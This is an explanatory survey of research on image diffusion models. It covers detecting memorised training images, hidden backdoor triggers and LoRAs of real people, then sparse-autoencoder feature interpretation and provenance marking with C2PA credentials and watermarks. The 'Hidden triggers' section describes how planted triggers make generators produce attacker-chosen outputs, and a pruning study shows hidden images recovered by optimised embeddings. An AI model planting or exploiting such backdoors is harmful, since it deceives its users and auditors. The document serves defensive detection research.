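An image generator has memorised a training image if the right prompt makes it reproduce all or part of that image. The copy may be nearly pixel-perfect (verbatim memorisation), or only a part, such as the background, may recur (template memorisation). Such a copy can expose a private photograph or infringe copyright, though it isn't a deepfake. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan"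 to avoid imitating a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl.

With an ordinary prompt, different starting noise leads to different pictures. A memorised prompt leads to the same picture from almost any noise, so it must steer the denoiser much more strongly than usual. Classifier-free guidance already computes the noise estimate with and without the prompt, and Wen and colleagues measure how far apart the two estimates are, averaged over T steps:

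d = (1/T) · Σ ‖ε(zₜ, t, c) − ε(zₜ, t, empty)‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a latent had only two values. If an ordinary prompt shifts the two noise estimates by 0.03 and 0.04, d is 0.05. If a memorised prompt shifts them by 0.3 and 0.4, d is 0.5. A threshold between 0.05 and 0.5 would separate the prompts.

Wen and colleagues tested the measure on 500 prompts that Stable Diffusion 1 had memorised and 2,000 that they assumed it had not. Using only the first denoising step of a single image, the method reached an AUC of 0.960 and found 76.0% of the memorised prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. After ten steps it found 94.4%, in 1.9 seconds. The alternative, generating 16 pictures from a prompt and checking how alike they were, took about 40 seconds and found 52.3%. Partial copies (template memorisation) are harder to detect because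 they tend to give lower values of d.

If 100 of 100,000 requests used a memorised prompt, the ten-step test would flag 94 of them, along with 999 ordinary prompts. A company can tolerate that many false alarms if it responds to a flag only by comparing the output with its training images, but not if it refuses every flagged request.

Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, explain when the measure works. If the probability that the model assigns to different latents is pictured as a landscape, a memorised image is a narrow peak. At high noise, the landscape curves about equally in every direction, so the size of the difference that the prompt makes is a good indication of how sharp the peak is. At low noise, the curvature depends on the direction, and size alone separates memorised prompts from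 others less well. At this stage, the difference tends to point the same way as the estimate without the prompt.

Their score is a weighted sum of the size at high noise and the cosine similarity of those two directions at low noise. Computing it takes two passes with the prompt and two without, all on pure noise, so it requires no denoising. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, it outperformed earlier methods that skip denoising and was about five times as fast as the best of them. *Broken Memories* (2026) uses another signal, an unusually large change in the latent from one step to the next, and reports better detection than earlier measures in most settings.

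### Can an auditor locate a memorised image?

If a few parts of the network stored each memorised image, a developer could find them and switch them off. *Finding NeMo* (2024) looked for such parts in the value layers of cross-attention, which determine what information each token passes to the picture. It first selected neurons with unusually high activations for a memorised prompt, then tested them individually and kept those that affected copying. Deactivating these neurons interrupted the copying. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) found very similar sets of neurons for different groups of memorised prompts, and concluded that memorisation occupies a compact part of the model.

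Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, showed that switching off these parts hides the images without removing them. They pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with NeMo and with a second method, Wanda. Then, instead of using a written prompt, they adjusted the vectors that the text encoder normally supplies, in up to 50 small steps, to make the model reproduce each image. The table gives the share of images that the model copied in at least one of ten attempts.

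| Images and model | Original prompt | Adjusted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised images, unpruned model | 98% | – |
| Memorised images, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised images, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Other training images, unpruned model | 0% | 0% |

The last row matters because a long enough search can make a generator produce almost any picture. This took more than 500 steps for images the model had not memorised. A photographer could therefore use the same search to check whether an open model has memorised a particular photograph. But Kowalczuk and colleagues started from the vectors of the original caption, and a photographer may not know which caption the training data used.

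They also found that different vectors could produce the same memorised image through different activations, and that different pruning methods selected different weights for it. This is strong evidence against a single storage place. But Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, again report a local cause. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer. For each head, they compared the attention maps with and without the prompt:

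S = 1 − cosine similarity(A with prompt, A without prompt)

For memorised prompts, a few heads in the early layers had far higher scores than the rest. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in a layer greatly reduced copying, while weakening the three lowest-scoring ones had almost no effect.

The two results may be compatible. A few attention heads could carry the signal from the known caption to the memorised image, while other inputs produce the same image without relying on them. In that case, these heads are useful for detecting a memorised prompt, but weakening them might not remove the image from the model.

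All this evidence comes from old generators. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts. Lian and colleagues also used 219 prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but its developers had removed duplicates from the training data. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that verbatim copies are much rarer in models trained on deduplicated data. To test a current model, an auditor could create known cases of memorisation by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a small set of pictures, as Lian and colleagues did with 2,500 captioned photographs.

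### Hidden triggers

A model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until a particular word or symbol appears in the prompt, then produces an output chosen by whoever planted the trigger. Ordinary test prompts are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

*T2IShield* (2024) detects triggers from cross-attention maps. In a normal prompt, the maps for "cat" and "bird" differ because the two animals are in different places. When a trigger is present, the maps for all the words have a similar structure because the trigger overrides the other words. *T2IShield* calls this the "Assimilation Phenomenon". One of its two tests measures how alike the maps are using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a map's squared values. The other compares how the maps vary together.

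Suppose a picture had only two positions. If the map for "cat" is (0.8, 0.2) and the map for "bird" is (0.2, 0.8), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each map is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 from that average. If both maps were (0.6, 0.4), the distance would be 0, which would be suspicious.

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks attention through the denoising steps. It argues that a general detector can't assume where the trigger is, since the trigger may be in the text encoder, the U-Net or an added file. It also describes UFID, which generates several variations of a picture and measures how similar they are. If a trigger always gives the same result, the variations should be very similar.

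A memorised prompt would also produce a tight cluster, so UFID's test could wrongly flag memorisation as a backdoor. Checking attention maps could cause false alarms too. A prompt with one subject and several adjectives may give similar maps for every word, since they all describe the same object. A fair evaluation of either method should include memorised and single-subject prompts among the harmless examples.

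These methods also need a prompt that contains the trigger. A company can check each prompt as it arrives, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger doesn't know which prompt to test. Examining the weights avoids this problem. At the UK AI Security Institute, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on LoRAs, the small add-on files that people use to fine-tune image generators, in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. They wanted to find files made to generate child sexual abuse material without generating any of it, so they used harmless files trained on faces of different ages as a stand-in.

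In 60 of these files, the age group appeared only after a trigger. A classifier given the weights still identified whether the hidden subjects were children, youths or adults, with an average AUC of 0.83. It did best on children (0.96) and worst on youths (0.68). Africa and colleagues compare the average with a chance level of 0.33, but guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the result is good but less striking than they suggest. The classifier also perfectly separated files with triggers from files without them, but the two groups had different training images, so it may have detected that difference instead of the trigger.

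**False alarms among shared files.** Creators of harmless LoRAs often use unusual words to call up a style or character. Africa and colleagues found such words in 12.4% of 13,224 shared files with detailed training records. Only 22 files had the full combination of signs that the researchers associate with a hidden trigger, and none is a confirmed case. Even if all 22 were malicious, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would also flag about 660 harmless files.

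### Downloadable models of real people

Most files that make a generator depict a particular person are openly labelled as such. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four fifths of the models were LoRAs. Many creators said they had used as few as 20 pictures to train a model. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

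Hawkins and colleagues also examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, another sharing site. They judged from names and descriptions that 2,083 were for making deepfakes, and 96% of these depicted women. The count depends on creators' tags and excludes files that people keep or trade privately. It also doesn't show how many images anyone made, because the researchers chose not to run the models.

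After that count, in May 2025, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Users then copied many of the files elsewhere, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. A ban also gives uploaders a reason to leave out the person's name, and a search for tags would miss those files.

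### How weights encode a face

A LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and adds a correction, ΔW, to some of its weight matrices. Two copies of a generator fine-tuned this way therefore differ only in their corrections, which researchers can compare directly.

*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) studied more than 60,000 models, each fine-tuned on one person. Each model is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and these points lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions. Moving a model in a straight line within this subspace changed a trait of the person depicted, and choosing a new point there produced a model of a new face that stayed consistent from picture to picture. The weights therefore encode identity as a combination of traits. Models of dog breeds and car types had similar subspaces. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) trained networks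 to predict traits such as facial hair from the weights alone.

Africa and colleagues explain why the direction of a correction is informative. In the simplest case,

ΔW = γ · w · aᵀ

where a is the input pattern that activates the correction, w is what the correction adds to the layer's output, and γ is its strength. If w is (0.6, 0.8), a is (1, 0) and γ is 5, the first column of ΔW is (3, 4) and the second is zero. Doubling γ changes the first column to (6, 8), but its direction is still (0.6, 0.8). Their method extracts the strongest such output direction, called u₁, from each cross-attention value layer. These are the same kind of layers in which *Finding NeMo* looked for memorisation. A linear classifier then reads all the directions together.

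The AUC averaged 0.976 on 957 LoRAs of seven kinds of subject, including faces, birds and textures. A classifier trained to tell age groups apart had an AUC of 0.992, and multiplying all the weights by four made no difference. It also gave no confident age predictions for 627 files unrelated to age. The researchers found two moderately effective ways to evade it, but withheld the details. They did not test whether u₁ identifies an individual.

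### Screening shared files

Researchers have screened Civitai files by their weights for adult content, but not for likenesses. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on compressed weights to separate ordinary from sexual LoRAs for SDXL. Its AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.832 when they rescaled every layer's correction to the same size. The classifier had relied partly on the size of the corrections, which tend to be larger in sexual LoRAs because of how their creators train them.

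The paper's own method, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise to the fine-tuned model and averages the activations over the denoising steps, without decoding an image. Its AUC was 0.924 before the rescaling and 0.943 after. It was also tested on 126 LoRAs that were made to generate child sexual abuse material and held by authorised organisations, and it identified all of them. Only 18 of those were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, though, and a detector that found 18 out of 18 could still have a true recall of about 85%. Gaussian probing falsely flagged 4.2% of ordinary LoRAs for Flux.

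The closest work on likenesses is SCOPE, from Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*. It assumes that the uploader has not disclosed what the file depicts, and works as follows:

1. Find the input patterns to which the LoRA's corrections respond most strongly. These correspond to a in the formula above.
2. Search for words and phrases whose vectors match those patterns, and combine them into prompts. This needs no images.
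3. Generate five images from each of the best prompts, both with and without the LoRA.
4. Choose the prompt whose images are consistent with one another, similar to those from the other prompts, and unlike the original model's images.

For a LoRA of the actor Brad Pitt, the chosen prompt contained fragments of his name. Qiu and colleagues scored each chosen prompt by the cosine distance between the CLIP features of images it produced and those of images produced by the LoRA's real trigger. They counted a distance of 0.3 or less as a match. For real people on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the distance averaged 0.078, compared with 0.396 for the best alternative that also had no information about the target. When the trigger was a meaningless string instead of a name, the distance rose to 0.224.

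Choosing the prompt from the weights alone worked almost as well, at 0.096, but a reviewer still has to generate pictures to see who appears in them. CLIP may also give two different people a high similarity score if they look alike, so a face recognition network would be a stricter test. SCOPE covers only LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which make up 22.5% of the 63,288 LoRAs surveyed by Africa and colleagues. LoRAs for Flux make up 68.7%. Qiu and colleagues warn that a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a problem with the file.

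No one appears to have published a tested method for screening shared models for real people's likenesses using only the models' weights. A platform could train a reference LoRA on pictures of each person who asked for protection and compare newly uploaded models with it. However, the platform would then have to build and store the kind of model those people want removed.

### What each finding can establish

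| | Memorised image | Hidden trigger | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evidence | The prompt shifts the noise estimate unusually far | Attention maps become alike, or the weights contain traces of a hidden subject | The direction of the weight changes reflects the subject |
| Known cases for testing | Published lists of memorised prompts | Models that researchers have altered themselves | Models of people whose identity is known |
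| How to confirm a finding | Compare the output with the training image | Compare outputs with and without the trigger | Identify the person, then ask about consent |

An auditor can identify memorised images and hidden triggers by looking at the model's output. If the output matches a training photograph, the model has memorised it, and if one odd word in the prompt replaces the whole scene, the model has a trigger. Researchers can also use known cases to calculate recall and false-positive rates for both tests.

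A likeness detector can have such rates too, but only for identifying who the model depicts. Like a monitor's activations, the weights contain no information about consent, since an actor and a stranger could train identical LoRAs on the actor's publicity photographs. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in the model descriptions they examined, and suggest that platforms require evidence of it before hosting a model of a real person.

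## Find out what the internal features mean

Most of the probes and monitors described so far work without anyone knowing what their input activations represent. Wukong can stop a violent image at step 10 even if its developers can't name the features it relies on. Interpreting those features takes a lot of work, so it should provide something the classifier alone doesn't. It might reveal that the classifier relies on a shortcut, give a moderator a reason to check, or locate the content to block. Researchers can now name many features inside image generators, but they have hardly tested whether the names help detect deepfakes.

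### Splitting activations into features

Single activations are hard to interpret because a network can represent more concepts than it has activations, with each concept spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the autoencoder that compresses pictures for Stable Diffusion.) It takes the list of activations h at one position and rewrites it as a sum of features from a large learned set:

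ĥ = b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Each feature f is a direction, which means a list of numbers as long as h. Each s is the strength of that feature for this input, and b is a constant list. A small network computes the strengths from h. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ |sⱼ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

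Suppose h is (3.1, 4, 2), b is zero and λ is 0.1. One feature, (0.6, 0.8, 0), tends to be active on tears, and another, (0, 0, 1), on streets. With strengths of 5 and 2, they add up to (3, 4, 2). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.1 × (5 + 2) = 0.7, so L is 0.71. Three features that each copy one activation would reproduce h exactly, but their strengths add up to 9.1, so L would be 0.91. Training therefore favours the description with two features. It doesn't label them, so a person or a language model has to look at the images that activate each feature most and choose a label, such as "tears" or "street".

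The studies of image generators below mainly enforce sparsity in a simpler way, by keeping the strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

### Features inside image generators

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) say in *One-Step is Enough* that they were the first to train sparse autoencoders on a modern text-to-image model. They used SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that makes a picture in one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 blocks that draw on the prompt, and they trained a separate autoencoder for each of the four most influential. With 1.5 million prompts and 256 positions per picture, each autoencoder had 384 million lists of activations to learn from. The best version had 5,120 features, of which 160 were active at each position, still far too many for a moderator to read.

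Of the four blocks, one mostly affects composition, another adds local detail, and a third sets colour, texture and style. The role of the fourth is unclear. The autoencoders were trained only on one-step generation, but they also described the activations well when SDXL Turbo used four steps and when the original SDXL used 20. A company might therefore be able to change the number of steps without retraining a monitor built on these features.

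In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) studied Flux.1 Schnell, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. At first, more than 99% of the features were almost never active, because a few directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations. Rescaling the activations brought this share below 30%.

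Shabalin and colleagues also automated the labelling with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave it the images that most activated a feature, with the active areas painted blue, and it described what the images had in common. It then judged whether other images fitted the description. Sparse features generally did better on this test than individual neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. The researchers warn that features that only track something simple, such as a colour, may also score well.

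In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder with up to 73,728 features per layer to study PixArt-α, another diffusion transformer. Because activations differ greatly between early and late denoising, the autoencoder adjusts its input to the current timestep. They report features for depth (near, far and shadow), for kinds of object such as eagles, and for parts such as an eagle's beak. To find a feature, they collected 1,000 images containing the same element and looked for what the activations had in common. They illustrate the results with examples but don't give recall or false-positive rates for any feature, both of which a detector would need.

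**Following a feature through the denoising steps.** Activations at one step are largely predictable from those at the step before, so an autoencoder trained on the whole process spends most of its features on content that is merely carried forward. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) removed the predictable part first:

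rₜ = hₜ − (W · hₜ₋₁ + c)

Here t counts the sampled steps in order, and W and c are fitted to many generated pictures. If the formula predicts 1.8 for an activation and the true value is 2.5, the autoencoder receives the difference, 0.7. Its features then describe what each step adds. Yeung and colleagues sampled six steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which gives five transitions. For 64% of the features, at least three fifths of the effect fell on a single transition. Without the subtraction, this was true of 4% of the features.

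Yeung and colleagues tested when features act by switching the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. The five features that changed most identified the right step in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows when a feature acts, but they say that its meaning and causal role remain open.

### Switching a feature on during generation

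To test whether a generator uses a labelled feature, researchers add the feature to the activations while the picture is forming:

h′ = h + a · f

The number a sets the strength of the change, and a negative value weakens the feature. The change can be limited to chosen positions, such as those of a face. If adding a "tears" feature to a face produces tears, the generator can use that direction to draw them. With classifier-free guidance, Surkov and colleagues add the feature in the pass with the prompt and subtract it in the pass without the prompt. Guidance amplifies the difference between the two passes, so adding the feature to both would largely cancel the effect.

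Surkov and colleagues tested this systematically with about 300 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other. Both pictures start from the same noise. They outlined the animal in each, ranked the features by how much more active they were in one outline than in the other, and transferred the top-ranked ones from one picture to the other. A good edit brings the picture closer to the new prompt while changing little else. Sparse features did better than neurons on this measure in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, which sometimes moved elsewhere in the picture instead. Sparse features also did better than a simple baseline that transfers all the activations inside the outline, though the researchers call that baseline highly effective too.

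Flux was harder to steer. A feature for anime style changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person", and weakening a feature sometimes removed only small details. In *TIDE*, changing features erased Rococo ornament from a building and made a boy look older. The researchers acknowledge that complex edits still turn out poorly.

These experiments are much better evidence than labels alone, but they don't measure how well a feature detects what it is named after. A "tears" feature could produce tears whenever someone switches it on, yet stay inactive in half of all pictures with tears and also activate for rain.

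Even a successful edit doesn't prove that training found a meaningful feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.73 on causal editing and 0.87 on interpretability, while the trained ones scored 0.72 and 0.90. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Studies of image generators should therefore include a random version among their baselines.

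### No comparison on misuse yet

None of these four studies used its features to detect misuse. Surkov and colleagues mention deepfakes only as a reason to understand generators better. Shabalin and colleagues leave classification to future work. Yeung and colleagues say such features had earlier been used to control what a generator draws and to make it unlearn concepts. No published study appears to have tested whether a generator's sparse features detect deepfakes or forbidden content better than a plain probe trained directly on the activations.

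In the closest comparison, *LOCUS* (2026) trained classifiers to predict which of ten colours an autoregressive image generator would give an object. A plain probe was right 67.1% of the time and a probe on sparse features from an autoencoder 66.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The autoencoder had only 256 features, 148 of which had a single clear meaning. The sparse features were easier to interpret, but they didn't improve accuracy.

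Yeung and colleagues also compared classifiers that used sparse features with classifiers that used the activations themselves. The task was to find the step at which the prompt changed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the size of the change removed, the sparse features reached 54% and the activations 60%. On a diffusion transformer, where the researchers switched the class of object instead of the prompt and did not remove the size of the change, the sparse features did better, at 80% against 68%. So sparse features can sometimes make information easier for a classifier to use. But a company running a generator already knows when the prompt changed, so this result has no direct use in moderation.

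### The Deepfake Detective

In *The Deepfake Detective*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) apply a sparse autoencoder to a deepfake detector rather than an image generator. They built the detector by adding a classifier for real and fake faces to the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. They used 250 real and 250 fake faces from a public collection. They report nearly perfect accuracy on the training images but give no figure for held-out images, so readers can't tell whether the detector works on new ones.

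Sahoo and Junkin's autoencoder uses the loss formula above, but it has only an eighth as many features as the layer has activations. It compresses the activations, whereas most sparse autoencoders spread them over a larger set of features. To find out what the features respond to, Sahoo and Junkin distorted ten faces in four ways, at eight strengths each. They warped the geometry, changed the lighting, blurred the edge of the face or shifted its colour, and measured how each feature's activity correlated with the strength of the distortion.

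Most features barely tracked the distortions. More than 80% of the 16,384 had a correlation below 0.2 in either direction, so the strength of the distortion accounted for less than 4% of the variation in each. Only a few hundred exceeded 0.5. Some of those may well be useful, such as one that responded to warping, but genuine photographs that the researchers had distorted activated the same kinds of features. The features respond to blur or warping whether the picture is real or synthetic, so an out-of-focus family photograph might activate them too.

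The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of features active for a typical image, 5% to 15% in the main text and about 21% in the appendix. Strengthening selected features made the detector more accurate, but Sahoo and Junkin don't compare this with strengthening random features, or compare their features with a plain probe. They describe the work as a first step and list the small dataset and the artificial distortions among its limits. The paper gives no evidence about whether a generator's features can be used to detect deepfakes.

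### Finding shortcuts

The best reason to interpret a detector's features is that doing so can reveal when it is right for the wrong reason. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) plotted the features of a CLIP model fine-tuned to detect forgeries. Faces of the same person still formed clusters, as did pictures of the same kind of object, so the model was partly sorting pictures by what they showed. Weakening this content information made the features depend more on whether a picture was real.

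Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, described the cues in words. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP features of photographs and synthetic images made from matching descriptions, then compared its scores with 168 photographic attributes written as opposites, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". Images with clean framing and clean low-light rendering tended to get higher synthetic scores, while those with an instant-film texture, a documentary look or legible text tended to get lower ones.

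These are only correlations, but they suggest where the detector might fail. It could mistake a professional's tidy night photograph for a synthetic image, or a fake in the style of a press photograph for a real one. The detector failed badly on an older collection of mostly GAN images. Its AUC was 0.094, which means it usually ranked real photographs as more synthetic than fakes. Willi and colleagues found that a detector trained on the older images relies on different cues, mainly processing faults.

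Sparse autoencoders can find shortcuts too, as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) showed with language models. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, one feature separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers first found this problem with the autoencoder, but they could have found it without one, because a plain probe also responded most to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

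Researchers have also found what image detectors rely on without having to name an internal feature. Grommelt and colleagues exposed the JPEG shortcut by compressing test files, and Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva traced their detector's evidence to low frequencies by mixing photographs with generated copies. Such experiments work well when investigators already suspect something, such as compression or frequency, but interpreting the features is more useful when nobody knows what to suspect.

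### Explaining a verdict to a moderator or a court

SHAP identified the activations behind FRIDA's source attributions but not what they represented, so a moderator could do little with the result. Named features could be more helpful. If a linear classifier uses them as input, each feature contributes its strength times its weight to the score. Suppose "unnaturally smooth skin" has a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5, and "film grain" has a strength of 1 and a weight of −0.8. They contribute 3.0 and −0.8. A moderator can check whether the skin is really smooth, and a defence lawyer can point out that smooth skin is weak evidence because portrait photographers often retouch it.

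*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier of this kind for text. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, then predicted from the description alone how active the feature would be in other documents. The classifier could use only features whose predicted activity correlated with their true activity at 0.7 or more. This is a good safeguard that studies of image detectors could also use.

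However, restricting a detector to named features may reduce its accuracy. The full CLIP classifier by Willi and colleagues had an AUC of 0.921, but a version that could use only the 168 attributes reached 0.834. Given a real and a synthetic image, the restricted version would rank them in the wrong order about 17% of the time, roughly twice as often as the full classifier. They also trained a separate detector that chose a short list of concepts for each image, but its highest-ranked concepts changed when they retrained it with a different random start. In court, an opposing expert could retrain such a detector on the same data and present a different list of reasons.

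Labels can also be wrong or incomplete. In the language-model study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature was accurately labelled "mentions of living rooms", but it detected the phrase well only in English. Its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. A feature labelled "face of a crying woman" could similarly miss older women or faces in unusual lighting, and the label would not show this.

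### Locating content to block

A sparse autoencoder computes each feature's strength at every position, so it can show where a feature is active. In SDXL Turbo, the resulting map has 16 by 16 positions, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of a 512 by 512 image. This resolution is fine enough to locate a naked body but coarse for a tear 16 pixels long.

A plain linear probe can also produce such a map if its weights are applied at every position. The average of these local scores equals the score for the averaged activations, before the final conversion to a number between 0 and 1. The sparse features add names, so a moderator could see "blood" in one place and "weapon" in another instead of a single map of risk.

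Removing the content is less reliable than locating it. In SDXL Turbo, deleting an object sometimes only moved it elsewhere, so a company that wants to be sure the content doesn't appear should stop the generation or check the finished image.

### Plain probes are strong rivals

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of sparse and plain probes, but on language models, so it is only indirect evidence about image generators. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and used the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The sparse probe was a linear classifier on up to 128 features, chosen because they differed most between the yes and no examples. The plain probes used five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, trained on the activations themselves.

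For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. Including sparse probes among the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test AUC. Sparse probes also didn't help when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. Such differences are usual in deepfake detection because new generators keep appearing.

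How often the sparse probes outperformed the plain ones depended heavily on how the plain ones were set up. When the sparse probes could use every token in a text and the plain probes only the last, the sparse probes did better in 19.6% of comparisons. That fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the plain probes a good way to use every token too.

Sparse features did do better in one case. Kantamneni and colleagues found many wrong labels in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On those sentences, a single sparse feature was right more often than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. Collections of deepfakes also contain wrong labels, so the same comparison may be worth trying on images.

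The text detector by Dugan and colleagues seems to contradict the general pattern, but its advantage may come from leaving the language model unchanged, as it did with frozen CLIP. On an unfamiliar test collection, the sparse detector built from the original model's activations had an AUC of 95.3 (on a scale of 0 to 100), compared with 85.6 for a fine-tuned neural network. When the researchers built the sparse detector from the fine-tuned network instead, its AUC was only 82.4. A plain probe on the original model's activations would settle the question, but the comparison doesn't include one.

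Plain probes on frozen vision networks already detect synthetic images very well. *SSAFE* (2026) trained a single linear layer on features from a frozen encoder, using carefully selected training images, and reports better results than the leading deepfake detectors. *DNA* (2026) argues that a small set of neurons in a pre-trained vision model is already sensitive to forgeries. If so, a detector could use those neurons as inputs without needing a sparse autoencoder. Neither method uses a generator's activations.

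### A politician is not a deception

Most of the features that researchers have named describe what a picture shows. A feature for tears might be active exactly where the tears are in the White House's edited photograph, but it would be just as active in a genuine photograph of a crying woman. Combining features doesn't separate real pictures from fake ones either, because "politician", "handcuffs" and "news photograph" together could describe a fake arrest, a real one or a scene from a film.

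A company could use such a combination to choose which images to check more strictly, but the decision would still depend on information from elsewhere.

To judge whether a picture is synthetic, an examiner would need features that respond to its origin instead of its content. Nobody has shown that the named features of SDXL Turbo, Flux or PixArt-α do this.

### How to test whether interpretation helps

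A fair test would compare a probe on sparse features with a plain probe under the same conditions.

1. Use the same labelled images for both, matched and divided as in any fair detector test. For a generation-time monitor, also keep some kinds of prompt out of the training data.

2. Give both probes the same layers, timesteps and guidance passes. Otherwise a better result may come from extra access instead of from the sparse features.

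3. Put equal effort into tuning both. Include a sparse autoencoder with random features, to find out whether its training contributed anything. Report the cost of that training too, since a plain probe needs none of the 384 million lists of activations that Surkov and colleagues used for each block.

4. Set both thresholds to the same false-positive rate, such as 1%, and compare recall. With 1,000 synthetic test images, a difference of two points is only 20 images, so the developers should also report how many images each probe caught that the other missed.

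5. Test the explanations on people. Give one group of moderators only the verdict, another the verdict with a plain probe's map, and a third the verdict with named features. Count how many wrong verdicts each group corrects and how many right ones it overturns. To test whether interpretation exposes shortcuts, compress only the real photographs in a training set and measure how long investigators take to notice with each tool.

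Sparse features could match the plain probe on recall and still be worth using if moderators correct more mistakes with them. If the two methods also tie on corrections, the plain probe is the better choice because it needs less compute and has fewer parts that can fail.

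## Mark images at the source and check the mark

A company that runs an image generator can record an image's origin when it makes the image, so that others can check it later without relying on traces left by accident. Two common kinds of record are signed metadata, which is stored in the image file, and invisible watermarks, which change the pixels slightly. Researchers have also hidden patterns in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. A checker has to run the generator backwards to find them.

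### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Users know the records as Content Credentials. They work like this:

1. The generator's software writes a record of which tool made the picture and when.
2. It computes a hash of the image data, a short number that changes if any of the data does.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key that only the company holds.
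4. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature against the company's public certificate.

A valid credential proves that the holder of the key attached this record to this exact image. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA specifications, points out that the credential doesn't prove the scene is real. If a camera that signs its photographs took a picture of a deepfake on a screen, the credential would still be valid.

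Forging a credential from OpenAI would require OpenAI's key, so false alarms should be very rare. But OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that uploading, downloading, resizing or converting a file can remove or break the metadata that holds the credential. Taking a screenshot can do the same. A picture that reaches a newsroom through several social media platforms may therefore have lost its credentials without anyone trying to remove them.

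### A watermark in the finished pixels

An invisible watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the one that Google puts on all its AI-generated images. One network, f, makes tiny changes to a finished image x, and a second network, g, looks for those changes. During training, g receives a marked and an unmarked version of each image after a random alteration τ, such as compression or cropping. Training minimises

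ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The term ℓ penalizes wrong answers from g, which should return +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one. The function d measures how different the two versions look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Raising ε makes the mark easier to detect but also easier to see. The mark can also carry a short message, which Google uses to serve different generators with one system.

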